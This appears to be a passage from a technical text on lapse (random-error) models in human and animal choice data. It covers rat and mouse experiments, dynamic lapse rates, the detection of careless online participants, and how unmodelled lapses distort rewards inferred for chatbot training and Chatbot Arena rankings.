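The lapse mixture assumes that lapses occur randomly and independently, with the same probability ε for every kind of question, throughout the session, and for every rater. The analyst therefore has only one lapse rate to estimate. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested these assumptions, often on rats and mice, and have found exceptions to all of them.

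### Rats that err less for a bigger drop

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, rats judged whether a one-second train of flashes, clicks or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. They went to a right port for fast or a left port for slow, and got a drop of water if correct. Across 17 rats and about 350,000 trials, the fitted ε averaged 0.17 with flashes alone, 0.21 with clicks alone and 0.06 with both.

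Clumsy movements cannot explain why the rats lapsed less when they had both flashes and clicks, because clumsiness should send a rat to the wrong port equally often in all three conditions. Inattention might explain it, since the two signals together are harder to ignore. The experimenters therefore added trials in which the clicks varied as usual but the flashes always came at 12 per second, too close to the boundary to help the rat choose. These trials were as conspicuous as the others with both signals, and an inattentive rat could not have told them apart. Yet the rats lapsed more on them than on the others, about as much as with clicks alone. This comparison rests on five rats, of which only three lapsed much.

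The paper's explanation is that the rats were exploring. A rat that is not quite sure what each port pays has a reason to try the apparently worse one now and then. When the train is unmistakably fast, the model gives the probability of going left as

error floor = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (0 − r))) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · r))

where r is the reward at the right-hand port, and β falls as the rat becomes less certain of what the ports pay. This is the Boltzmann formula again. However obvious the flashes are, the value gap between the ports can never exceed one drop of water, so the error rate levels off as the evidence gets stronger. It would keep falling if the drop got bigger. A floor in a psychometric function is therefore weak evidence for a floor in a reward model, because vision scientists plot errors against the strength of the stimulus and not against what the subject stands to lose.

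The experimenters tested this by changing only the right-hand reward, raising it from 24 to 36 microlitres for three rats and cutting it to 16 for another three. If lapses were slips of movement, neither change should affect them. If they were guesses by rats that had missed the signal, the rats should guess the side with the larger reward more often, which would change errors on both fast and slow trains. Only errors on fast trains changed, falling when the right-hand drop grew and rising when it shrank. If the floor is 8.5% at the normal drop, β stays fixed and value is proportional to volume, the formula implies a floor of about 3% for the larger drop and 17% for the smaller one. In another test, on five rats, the experimenters sometimes rewarded the wrong choice on fast trains, and errors rose on those trains only.

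On about 6% of trials, called "sure bets", a light marked the port with the water. The rats chose the wrong port on about 0.3% of these trials on one side and 1.1% on the other, and changing the size of the drops did not affect these rates. Slips of movement can therefore account for only a small part of the lapses on other trials, though a lit port also demands less attention than a train of flashes. Boltzmann choice with one fixed β wrongly predicts as many errors on sure bets as on the easiest trains, since the reward is the same. The exploration model avoids this problem only because its β rises when the rat is certain.

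Assuming a constant lapse rate would have led the experimenters to a false conclusion about how well the rats combined their senses. Combining two equally noisy senses can reduce an animal's noise by at most a factor of 1.41. Fits without lapses, with one lapse rate for all conditions, or with ε capped at 0.1 all made the rats look better than this limit. Extra lapses on single-sense trials flattened the psychometric curves for those trials, so the fits overstated the noise in each sense and set the predicted limit on performance too low. When each condition had its own lapse rate, the rats performed at the limit.

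### Do people explore too?

The paper suggests that exploration might explain some human lapses. People lapse more on tasks with abstract or unintuitive rules, and children both explore and lapse more than adults. People also appear to explore in a similar way when they choose repeatedly among uncertain rewards. But all the paper's own experiments are on rats, and there are several reasons to be cautious about applying the result to raters.

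The most important objection to the exploration model is that exploring is useful only if the chooser learns from it. A rat that tries the other port learns whether it has water, but a rater who marks the worse of two answers usually learns nothing, since the interface moves on to the next pair. The students in the lottery experiment of Loomes and colleagues could read both lotteries in full, so picking a dominated one could not teach them anything, yet they still sometimes did so. A defender of the exploration model could reply that people carry over habits from situations where trying things out is useful, and the paper on the model does say that a mistaken belief in changing rewards would keep even trained subjects exploring. That is possible, but it makes the model hard to test on people who get no feedback.

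People also learn the task differently, since a rater reads instructions and knows from the beginning what the buttons do, whereas the rats could learn the rule only through reward. The model predicts that lapses vanish once a subject is certain, so it does little to explain why a practised observer still errs on a few per cent of very easy trials. Blinks and wrong key presses seem a better explanation. The falling rate of trembles among the lottery students fits exploration, but it fits growing familiarity with the screen equally well.

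Exploration is a much more plausible explanation for demonstrations and purchases. A diner may expect to like a new dish less than her usual one and order it to find out. A learner that treats the order as a lapse loses very little, but one that treats it as a considered preference will overrate the dish, along with every other new dish she tries.

### Spells

Even if lapses are unrelated to the options, they may come in runs. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* with a hidden Markov model, in which the animal's state on each trial depends on its state on the previous trial instead of being drawn independently.

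The model has a small number of states, such as "engaged" and "biased to the left", each with its own choice rule. In Ashwood and colleagues' version the rule is a sigmoid with weights on the stimulus, a constant preference for one side, the animal's previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. An engaged animal puts nearly all the weight on the stimulus. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to every other between one trial and the next. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one, and "hidden" means that the analyst observes the choices but not the states.

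Expectation–maximisation, the algorithm used for robit regression, also fits this model. Starting from provisional weights and a provisional table, the computer estimates the probability of each state on each trial, given the choices before and after it. It then re-estimates each state's weights, counting every trial in proportion to the probability that the animal was in that state, and updates the table from the inferred moves between states. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

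The ordinary lapse model is a special case of a state-switching model. It has two states, in one of which the animal ignores the stimulus, and the chance of being in that lapse state on the next trial is the same whether or not the animal is lapsing now. If the probability of staying in a state is s, a visit to that state lasts 1/(1 − s) trials on average. A lapse rate of 20% therefore implies that visits to the lapse state last 1.25 trials on average.

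Mice stay in one state for far longer than they would if lapses were independent. Ashwood and colleagues analysed the first 90 trials of each session for 37 mice that turned a wheel to show on which side of a screen a pattern had appeared. A model with three states predicted new choices better than the lapse model for every mouse. Most mice had an engaged state and two biased ones, in which they leaned to the left or to the right. They stayed in the engaged state for a median of 24 trials at a time and in the biased states for 12 or 13, and they changed state at least once in 83% of sessions. One mouse got 90% of its answers right while engaged and about 60% in the biased states. Its overall score of 80% could make it look like a mediocre observer. A model in which the animal's strategy drifts gradually fitted worse than the three-state model for all 37 mice.

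A psychometric function cannot show whether lapses come in runs, because it plots the share of right answers against the stimulus and leaves out the order of the answers. Ashwood and colleagues give an example of a three-state model whose curve is indistinguishable from the lapse model's. The remedies of Wichmann and Hill and of Prins all work on that curve. If the questions arrive in random order, ignoring the runs need not bias the fit, since each kind of question still gets its share of lapses. But the fit will look more precise than it is, because 20 careless answers in one spell give much less evidence about how often the person lapses than 20 independent answers would.

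The lapsing mice did not choose at random either. Their errors leaned to one side for a dozen trials, and *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* suggests that such a bias can be sensible. In that study the stimulus appeared more often on one side for a while, and the mice tended to favor the likelier side and performed well by doing so. Similarly, a rater who has noticed that the better answer is usually the longer one might favor longer answers when she is tired.

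The evidence from people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues fitted data from 27 people who judged which of two clouds of moving dots moved more coherently, and a model with two or three states beat the lapse model for 24 of them. The gain was small. Two states made 500 new trials about 90 times more probable, whereas three states made the 900 test trials of the 80% mouse more probable by a factor of about 10^24. People used the stimulus in both states but favoured different answers, with a median of six switches between states in a session. This looks like a shifting criterion, with no sign that people stopped looking. Ashwood and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the difference between mice and people comes from the species or the task.

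### A lapse rate that moves

For people, the more useful version of the idea may be the one that Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, designed to fit on top of an existing choice model. It has two states. In the engaged state the person follows whatever rule the analyst has chosen, for instance the Boltzmann formula, and in the random state she picks evenly among the K options. Let a be the chance that an engaged person drifts off before the next question, b the chance that a person who has drifted off comes back, and q the current probability that she is in the random state. The analyst then goes through the answers in order and does three things at each:

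1. Calculate the probability of the recorded choice c, which is P(c) = (1 − q) · π(c) + q/K, where π(c) is the probability under the engaged rule.
2. Update the belief about her state with Bayes' rule: q′ = (q/K) / P(c).
3. Move to the next question: the new q is q′ · (1 − b) + (1 − q′) · a.

The formula for P(c) is the lapse mixture with q in place of ε. The likelihood is the product of all the P(c), and any standard fitting method can maximise it. If a and b add up to 1, the last step always returns a, whatever the person has just done, so the lapse rate is constant.

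Suppose that the rater with a 2% lapse rate lapses in spells of about 20 questions, so that a is 0.1% and b is 4.9%. If she picks the dangerous answer in the bleach question, where the value gap is 10, the probability that she is in the random state rises from 2% to 99.6%, and she starts the next question with a lapse rate of 95%. If she then picks the worse of two answers with a gap of 2, that choice has a pull of about 0.01, compared with 0.81 under a constant rate. Four right answers in a row on easy pairs bring her lapse rate back below one half.

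With a constant lapse rate, the learner in the earlier example gave a 91% probability that B was better after two surprising choices of B over A. If lapses come in spells of 20 questions, two such choices in a row raise that probability to only 17%, because a rater who clicked carelessly a moment ago is probably still doing so. If the second choice comes a day later, the probability reaches about 91%.

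The model does not allow for isolated slips. It treats one wrong button press as the start of a spell and discounts the next few answers, which may be good. An analyst can fix this by including a small constant lapse rate in the engaged state. If engaged raters also pick at random on 1% of questions, the probability of a spell after the error on the bleach question is only 67%.

Li and colleagues first tested their method, which lets the lapse rate change over time, on 3,000 simulated learners who had to discover which of two actions paid better while the answer kept reversing. Each learner chose at random for one long stretch. A model with a constant lapse rate spread the noise of that stretch over the whole session, so it performed too well during the lapse and too badly outside it. It also estimated less accurately how fast the learners learned. The changing rate had only a weak advantage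 when the lapse took up less than a fifth of the session, and the constant rate did slightly better when the simulated lapses were independent.

On real data the gains were modest. Li and colleagues reanalysed four published data sets from animals and people, with 48 to 504 subjects each. The moving rate fitted significantly better in only two of them, a foraging task and a gambling task with four decks of cards. The median improvement in log loss was between 0.16% and 1.21%, though a few subjects had very large improvements. The estimate of beta rose in two of the data sets, because the model no longer had to treat subjects as noisier throughout to explain their bad stretches. Assuming a lapse rate of zero lowers the estimate in the same way, but by more. Most subjects were engaged most of the time, which made it hard to estimate how quickly they returned from a lapse.

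Both studies checked their inferred states against response times, which their models had not used. The mice's most extreme response times came from the biased states. In the two human data sets with published times, Li and colleagues found that people were least likely to be engaged when they answered unusually fast or slowly, although the relation was weak for single answers. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* also reports a link between such states and bodily signals in mice. So the states seem to correspond to something real in the animal or person.

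### Careful people and careless people

All these models can be fitted to one person at a time, which is useful because lapse rates differ between people. von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengstrom (2011), in *Heterogeneity in risky choice behavior in a broad population*, gave lottery choices with real money at stake to a representative sample of 1,422 Dutch people. Their model described each person with four numbers: the curvature of her utility, her aversion to losses, her preference about when uncertainty is resolved, and her propensity to choose at random instead of on the basis of her preferences. All four helped to explain the choices. They were related to people's social and economic circumstances, but recorded characteristics did not account for all the differences between people, so an analyst cannot infer a person's lapse rate from her age and education alone.

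This is the most relevant evidence in the section for reward learning, since the subjects were ordinary people stating preferences. Differences in lapse rate between raters also considerably affect how much weight each answer should get. Suppose that 90 raters in 100 never lapse and 10 lapse on a fifth of their questions, for an average of 2%. A model with one lapse rate gives a wrong answer at a gap of 5 a 40% probability of being a considered choice. The true probability is 100% if the answer came from one of the 90 and only 5% if it came from one of the 10. The pooled model therefore gives too little weight to sincere dissent from careful raters and too much to answers from careless ones.

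When lapse rates differ between raters, errors concentrate in a few people. If each rater answered 20 easy pairs, about 3 in 100 raters from the mixed group would get three or more wrong, compared with 1 in 1,000 if everyone had the same 2% lapse rate.

### Catching inattention online

Researchers who recruit people over the internet usually try to find careless participants and drop them, but the methods rarely agree. In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023), 386 people from two online labour markets filled in mental health questionnaires and then played a game in which they had to find out which of three options paid most often. Each questionnaire contained one item that hardly anyone could truthfully endorse. The game flagged the 7% of people whose choices were no better than chance,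 and the odd items flagged 22%.

Each method has a blind spot:

- **Performance on the task.** Falling to chance takes carelessness nearly throughout, so someone who drifts off for a third of the session will pass. People who try hard and are bad at the game may fail.
- **Instructed items**, such as "Please select 'Strongly Agree'". Of the 49 online studies that Zorowitz and colleagues reviewed, 10 used these and only 2 used implausible items, even though the recommendations in personality psychology advise against instructed ones. A person who skims for such sentences can pass without reading anything else.
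- **Implausible items**, such as having competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics. If half the possible answers count as acceptable, a person who always clicks at random has a 3% chance of passing five such items, but one who does so a fifth of the time has a 59% chance.
- **Repeated questions.** The lottery students contradicted themselves, mostly without lapsing, about as often as a rater would on very easy pairs if she picked at random a fifth of the time. A repeat therefore says something about attention only if the question is easy. A person who always clicks on the left is perfectly consistent unless the interface swaps the sides.
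- **Response times.** A minimum time catches people who rush and misses those who are watching television, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that both have drifted off.

Zorowitz and colleagues show that undetected carelessness can bias scores for mania and depression upward. A bigger sample does not remove this bias, though many researchers tolerate carelessness because they expect it to average out. Most people have few symptoms, so most honest answers lie at the low end of the scale, while a person who clicks at random scores near the middle and appears to have symptoms. On the mania questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, attentive people scored 3.9 on average and people flagged as careless scored 10.2, while random clicking would give 10.5. Dropping the flagged people reduced the share above the clinical threshold from 13.0% to 4.0%, close to the rate of about 5% in the general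 population.

If people who answer the questionnaire carelessly also click carelessly in the game, symptoms will appear to go with poor learning, even if the two are unrelated. In a simulation with 15% careless participants, this produced a correlation of −0.31 between a rare symptom and accuracy, and practically none when the symptom was common. Zorowitz and colleagues found such correlations in two real samples totalling 779 people. The correlations disappeared after they dropped everyone the questionnaires had flagged. Dropping people for poor performance in the game was less effective. The risk of a false finding grows with the sample, because a larger sample makes a small systematic shift easier to detect. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, reach a similar conclusion about reported links between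 psychiatric traits and people's confidence in their own judgements. They also point to a habit of favouring high or low ratings, which can carry over from a questionnaire to a confidence scale.

Careless participants in Zorowitz and colleagues' study also tended to choose responses from the right half of the scale, regardless of what those responses meant, so they were not answering uniformly at random.

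The same thing can happen with chatbot comparisons. Suppose two groups of raters both prefer the safe answer to the dangerous one 99% of the time when they read, but one group lapses on 2% of questions and the other on 20%. They will choose the dangerous answer 2.0% and 10.8% of the time, a difference that is statistically significant with a few hundred answers from each group. A developer who fits a separate reward to each group would wrongly conclude that the second group minds dangerous answers less.

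### What to change in the model

If lapses depend on the kind of question, the analyst can give each kind its own rate, as the rat experimenters did. The kinds should be defined by something other than the rewards, such as answer length or screen layout. If the lapse rate can vary freely with the value gap, Boltzmann choice plus lapses can fit almost any error curve, so the data cannot test either part. The evidence that lapses respond to reward comes from rats working for water, which is a reason to check for the effect in human raters but hardly a reason to assume it. Changing the stakes on one side, as in the rat experiment, would be an informative test with people too.

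If lapses fall more often on one side or one part of the scale, the even split in the mixture should be replaced with the distribution g(c) introduced earlier, estimated from very easy questions. Shuffling the options doesn't help if lapses favour something in the answers themselves, such as their length, because the learner would fit that bias as a preference.

If people differ in how often they lapse, the model needs a lapse rate for each person, and analysts should compare groups only after allowing for these differences. Of the changes to the model, this one has the most support, with evidence from lotteries, questionnaires and perceptual tasks. Models of chatbot data, such as the one in *Users as Annotators*, have started to include individual rates.

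The moving lapse rate of Li and colleagues allows for lapses that come in spells and adds one parameter to the mixture. Starting the search from the best constant rate ensures that the model fits the data used for fitting no worse than a constant rate does. The method requires a record of who gave each answer and in what order. Long spells are well established in mice on perceptual tasks. In people, the evidence is mixed and comes from a few learning and gambling tasks. Raters who read long answers for hours may behave differently from both.

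A developer could easily test whether lapses come in runs by placing very easy pairs back to back at several points in a session. If the lapse rate is a constant 2%, a rater who gets one of these pairs wrong will get the next one wrong 1% of the time. If her lapses last 20 questions on average, she will get it wrong 47% of the time.

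## How a few large mistakes distort an inferred reward

Many analysts fit human choices with Boltzmann noise alone, even though they know that people lapse. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) name limited attention and changes of mood among the causes of wrong answers, but they model every error with a Gumbel distribution, which amounts to Boltzmann choice.

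Lapses hardly matter if the fitted reward is used only to predict which of two options a person usually picks, but they matter a great deal if it is used to weigh a rare, serious fault against small everyday merits.

### Ten to one becomes five to one

Suppose the rater with the 2% lapse rate cares about the safety and style of an answer. A safe answer is worth 10 more to her than an unsafe one, and each step up in style is worth 1. Beta is 1. She compares many pairs of answers, and each pair differs either in safety or by one step in style, but not both. A learner fits a Boltzmann model with one weight for safety, one for style, and no lapse term.

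Because each pair involves only one feature, the learner can fit each weight separately. If the rater picks the better answer in a share p of the pairs that test a feature, the log loss is smallest where σ(weight) = p, so

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

When she reads a safety pair she picks the safe answer 99.995% of the time, and when she lapses she picks it half the time. Together that makes

p = 0.98 · 0.99995 + 0.01 = 0.98996

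and the fitted safety weight is ln(0.98996 / 0.01004), or about 4.6. In the style pairs p is 0.98 · 0.731 + 0.01 = 0.726, which gives a style weight of 0.98. The style weight is almost right, but the safety weight has lost more than half its value, and the ratio between them has fallen from 10:1 to about 4.7:1.

In a pair outside the training data, an unsafe answer is five style steps better than a safe one. The rater thinks the safe answer is better by 5 and would choose the unsafe one only 1.7% of the time, mostly by lapsing. The fitted model gives the unsafe answer a reward 0.3 higher and predicts that she will choose it 57% of the time. It makes the same kind of error whenever the unsafe answer is between 4.7 and 10 style steps better. Training a chatbot on this reward will push it towards those answers.

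The table shows the weight that a Boltzmann fit assigns to a feature at three lapse rates.

| True weight | Fitted, 0.2% lapses | Fitted, 2% lapses | Fitted, 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

Lapses compress large weights most. However strongly a person feels, the fitted weight cannot exceed ln(2/ε − 1), which is 4.6 at a 2% lapse rate. If the person considers a fault twice as bad as an unsafe answer, the two get practically the same fitted weight. Even one lapse in 500 answers lowers a weight of 10 by almost a third.

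Adjusting beta does not help, because beta multiplies both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged. More data does not help either, since with 10,000 safety pairs the fitted weight is 4.6 with a standard error of 0.1, which is precise but wrong. With only 100 safety pairs, the fitted weight depends mostly on luck. The rater gets all of them right 36% of the time, and the weight then grows until something else in the method stops it. One wrong answer gives a weight of 4.6, and two give 3.9. The lapse-rate mixture with ε at 2% would recover the weights of 10 and 1 from a large sample of the same answers.

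### Which pairs the learner saw

The distortion is this large partly because no pair set safety against style. Suppose a third of the pairs test safety, a third test style, and a third pair a safe answer with an unsafe one that is five steps better in style. The rater nearly always rejects the unsafe answer, so a safety weight of 4.6 and a style weight of 0.98 no longer fit the choices. The best fit is now 7.4 for safety and 0.75 for style, a ratio of 9.8:1.

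This fit still predicts many choices wrongly. It predicts that the rater picks the better style 68% of the time, when she does so 73% of the time, and that she makes fewer than one error in 1,000 safety pairs, when she makes about ten. But it gets the trade-off nearly right, and the trade-off determines which answers a developer's system will favour.

Including a small number of such pairs helps only partly. If they make up 1% of the data, the weights are 5.3 for safety and 0.85 for style, a ratio of 6.2:1. The model then predicts that the rater will take the unsafe answer 27% of the time, and it still scores an unsafe answer higher if that answer is seven steps better in style.

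### What survives

If a person who lapses is equally likely to pick any option, lapses never change which of two options she picks more often. The mixture probability (1 − ε) · σ(gap) + ε/2 is above one half exactly when the gap is above zero. With K options, the mixture moves every probability towards 1/K by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. A model that fits every pair separately will therefore get the direction of every preference right, given enough answers.

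Lapses that favor one kind of answer can reverse a preference, but only a weak one. If a rater lapses on 2% of questions and picks the longer answer in 90% of those lapses, she will choose a worse, longer answer more than half the time only when the shorter one is better by less than about 0.03 in log-odds.

Few useful models fit every pair separately, because a model that does cannot predict choices between pairs it has not seen. In the last example, the model with two shared weights reversed a preference. A model that gives each answer its own score can also put answers in the wrong order, because each score has to fit several comparisons. Suppose answer A is better than C by 8, and raters compare the two directly. Answer B is better than C by 6, but raters never compare them directly. Instead, they compare B with D, which is 3 worse than B, and D with C, which is 3 worse than D. With 2%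 lapses, the Boltzmann fit puts A 4.6 above C. It puts B 5.6 above C, because lapses barely reduce the estimates of the two smaller gaps. The fit therefore ranks B above A, though A is better by 2.

This cannot happen, except by chance, if raters compare every answer with every other equally often. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the answers by their number of wins, and uniform lapses pull all the win rates towards one half without changing their order. Reward-learning data are seldom this balanced, because developers usually collect one comparison per pair of answers, with the pairs drawn from different questions.

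### When the wrong curve gives the right direction

A link function is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. Fitting Boltzmann choice to a person who lapses assumes the wrong link, because the person's true curve levels off at 1 − ε/2. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, and Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, studied a general form of this problem and found conditions under which the fitted weights are still right up to a common factor. Under those conditions, the fitted ratio of safety to style is correct and only the scale is wrong.

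Li and Duan allow the true link to be any curve, provided that the choice depends on the features only through their weighted sum. A constant lapse rate satisfies this. They also require that the loss be convex, as the Boltzmann log loss is, and that a best fit exist. Their third condition, which they call crucial, restricts the questions. Among pairs with the same total value gap, the average difference in style must be a linear function of that gap, and the same must be true of every other feature and every weighted sum of features.

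Feature differences that follow a joint normal distribution meet the condition. If the differences in safety and style were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the Boltzmann fit to the rater's answers would give weights of about 6.5 and 0.65, so the ratio would stay 10:1. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives an explicit formula for the common factor in the normal case.

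The rater's original questions break the condition badly. Pairs with a gap of 1 differ by one step in style, while pairs with a gap of 10 have the same style, and no straight line through zero passes through both points. Real comparisons of chatbot answers probably break it in the same way, since most pairs contain two safe answers and a few contain one that is dangerous. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud's admission that his assumption is "too restrictive to be generally applicable". Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, warn that ordinary least squares, the simplest estimator, may get even the direction wrong without the condition, and they derive a limit on the error.

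Cramer is more optimistic. He simulated choices with several error distributions and fitted a logit to each. The estimate of a weight whose true value was 1 was 0.96 when the errors were Gaussian, 0.84 when they took only two values, and 1.03 when they followed a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom. The average effect of the feature on the probability of choice hardly changed. It was 0.128 with the logistic errors that a logit assumes, and between 0.121 and 0.130 with the others. He concludes that the substantive results of a logit are quite robust. But his features were normally distributed, so the theory already predicts that the ratios between weights will be preserved, and none of his distributions produces occasional answers unrelated to the options. The average effect also describes typical choices in the data, and is little help in judging a rare trade-off between a serious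 fault and a pleasant style.

In one set of simulations in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, Guggisberg (2018) had people differ in how noisy their choices were, which resembles a population in which some people lapse more than others. The true weights were −2 and 1. With two options, 1,000 people and the largest differences in noise, the best-fitting logit had weights of −0.86 and 0.63, so the ratio of their sizes fell from 2:1 to 1.4:1. The signs were right, and Guggisberg shows that a logit with the wrong noise recovers them under conditions that are easy to meet. A learner can therefore usually trust a Boltzmann fit for the sign of a weight, such as whether safety is good, but not for its size.

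Many analysts use "robust" standard errors when they suspect that their model is wrong. Guggisberg found that these help little, if at all. They correct the width of the interval around an estimate, but here the estimate itself is wrong. In the setting above, intervals meant to contain the true value of −2 in 80% of data sets almost never did, with or without the correction.

### One slip in a long demonstration

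A demonstration contains many choices, so one slip might seem to matter less. For Boltzmann choice the opposite is true if the slip is costly enough. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* writes the probability of a demonstration as a product over its steps:

P(demonstration) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here, s is the situation at a given step, a is the action the person took, and the sum runs over every action a′ she could have taken. Q(s, a) is the reward of the action plus the expected value of continuing from the situation it leads to.

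Suppose a worker steers a cart through a warehouse to teach a robot the task. Hitting a shelf carries a penalty of 20. Her thumb slips once, and the cart hits a shelf. With beta at 1, that slip adds 20 units of log loss, about as much as 158 correct choices over an alternative that was worse by 2. If she hits the shelf once in 100 passes, the best-fitting penalty is ln(99), or about 4.6, instead of 20. If a detour carries a penalty of 8, the robot will then cut past the shelf and risk a collision where the worker would have gone around. After one slip, she would need about 485 million clean passes to bring the fitted penalty up to 20.

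The worker's other actions cannot make up for the slip, however clearly they show what she wants. She may steer away from the shelf at once, as people do after an accident. But a right choice between two actions raises the log-likelihood by at most 0.69 compared with choosing at random, however much was at stake, while a wrong one can lower it without limit. With four actions, the most it can rise is 1.39. The learner therefore gives her quick correction almost no weight next to the mistake. Sparse-noise inverse reinforcement learning looks for such isolated bad steps and discounts them.

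The learner's inference also depends on what the system records. If a wheel skids on a wet floor, a learner with a record of the worker's commands to the cart and an estimate of how often wheels skid will not attribute the skid to her. If the system records only the cart's path, the learner can mistake the skid for her choice.

### Assuming too much rationality

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also proves that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever beta the learner assumes. But if she makes one choice that loses some reward, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. A higher beta also makes the learner more confident in whatever it concludes. The paper therefore advises anyone who cannot estimate beta well to guess low.

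Its simulations used a grid of 100 squares in four colours, and the learner had to infer how much a simulated person liked each colour. Performance was measured by regret, which is 0 if a robot that follows the inferred reward does as well as one that knows the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than a robot moving at random. When the simulated people were much noisier than the default beta of 1 implied, the learner did far better after estimating beta from 20 answers about known rewards. Guessing beta too low increased regret only slightly, but it made the inferred values of the colours less accurate.

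Some of the simulated people did not follow the Boltzmann formula at any beta. One type was short-sighted and tended to judge a route by its most intense moment. For this type, regret was 0.37 when the learner used the default beta, 0.11 when it estimated beta and 0.05 when it knew the exact biases. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the gain from estimating beta is likely but not certain. Estimating beta did not help with people who were too optimistic about where their moves would lead.

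These biases affect every action, whereas lapses affect only a few, so the numbers provide little evidence about how well an estimated beta copes with lapses. The proof about a single bad choice applies to a lapse because it does not depend on why the person chose badly. Assuming a low beta reduces the effect of each lapse when the size of the rewards is fixed in advance, as it was on the grid, where the vector of colour values always had the same length. When the learner also estimates the size of the rewards, as in the rater's case, it compensates for the low beta by making the rewards larger.

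The paper also tested seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The controls were slippery, which made the demonstrations hard. Estimating beta helped with the demonstrations but made no difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people answering 25 comparisons each is too small a sample to reveal a lapse rate of a few per cent.

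### Two votes out of 57,477

Direct evidence shows that a few surprising answers can change a real result. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change the top-ranked model.

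Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the score gap between two closely ranked models. They then deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the ranking to check the result. Deleting two of the 57,477 votes was enough to put the other model ahead. In both votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. When they showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it rated them as easy to tell apart and the visitors' choices as the worse ones.

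These two votes look like the costly errors that have the strongest pull under Boltzmann noise, but they may not be lapses. Nobody knows whether the visitors misclicked or liked the shorter answer, and GPT-5.1 is only one more judge. Huang and colleagues point to narrow margins as a cause. When they removed all the matches of the second-placed model, they had to delete 38 votes to unseat the leader. Not every decisive vote involves an upset, either. They changed the top ten by deleting one match, between the models in tenth and eleventh place.

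Other data sets give stronger reasons to doubt that lapses are the main cause. When a language model judged Chatbot Arena, nine of 49,938 votes changed the leader, even though a language model can't misclick. In professional basketball, which has no raters, 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

Huang and colleagues also deliberately picked the most damaging votes to delete, whereas ordinary lapses are not selected for their effect. When they deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader of Chatbot Arena kept its place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of the eight other data sets kept theirs in every trial. Only one data set, the MT-bench benchmark, kept its leader after losing the most influential 1% of its human votes. They had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes to displace the leader. They credit its expert raters and carefully chosen questions, but it also ranks only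 six models, which may be further apart in quality.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and tracked three mid-ranked models. With 1% random votes, one model moved two places and the other two did not move. With 10%, one rose five places, another fell five, and the third stayed where it was. The paper gives a single rank for each setting, so it is hard to say how much of the movement depends on which votes happened to be replaced. Models in the middle of the ranking are close together, so five places may be a small difference in score. Zhao and colleagues also have no way to tell how many of the real votes are careless.

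If 2% of the votes were random, Chatbot Arena's data would contain about 1,150 of them. Most would cancel out between two leading models that face similar opponents, but the effect of a random vote depends on how evenly matched the models are. A random vote between two equal models doesn't change either one's expected number of wins, while at this 2% rate a model that always meets opponents five units worse loses about one extra match in 100. A leader that mostly plays weak models will therefore look worse than an equally good rival that mostly plays strong ones.

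### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Some learners choose each question based on the answers so far, usually the one whose answer is most uncertain. Chen and Liu describe such methods that assume the answers are consistent and use each answer to rule out some of the remaining possibilities. Chatbot Arena favours pairs of models whose relative strength is uncertain. Choosing questions this way reduces the number needed, but it gives an early lapse more influence than a late one.

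Suppose the learner is estimating how many style steps make up for an unsafe answer. The true number for our rater is 10, and the learner starts with a range of 0 to 32. It first offers her a safe answer and an unsafe one that is 16 steps better in style. She would prefer the unsafe answer by 6 steps, but she is not looking and clicks on the safe one. The learner's range narrows to 16 to 32. It then tests 24 steps, followed by 20, 18 and 17, and she correctly chooses the unsafe answer every time. A learner that treats every choice as correct rules out every number outside 16 to 17, and that range is consistent with all five of her choices.

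A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise keeps some doubt, but too little. After the first answer, the odds are about 300 to 1 in favour of 17 over 10. The four correct answers that follow only bring them down to about 100 to 1, because a rater with either number would have answered most of these questions the same way. With a 2% lapse term, the odds would be about 21 to 1. A question about 12 steps would be far more useful, because the rater would be 130 times as likely to choose the unsafe answer if the number were 10 as if it were 17. But the learner already assigns a high probability to one answer to that question, so it doesn't ask. A fixed list of questions spread over the whole range would have included one close to it.

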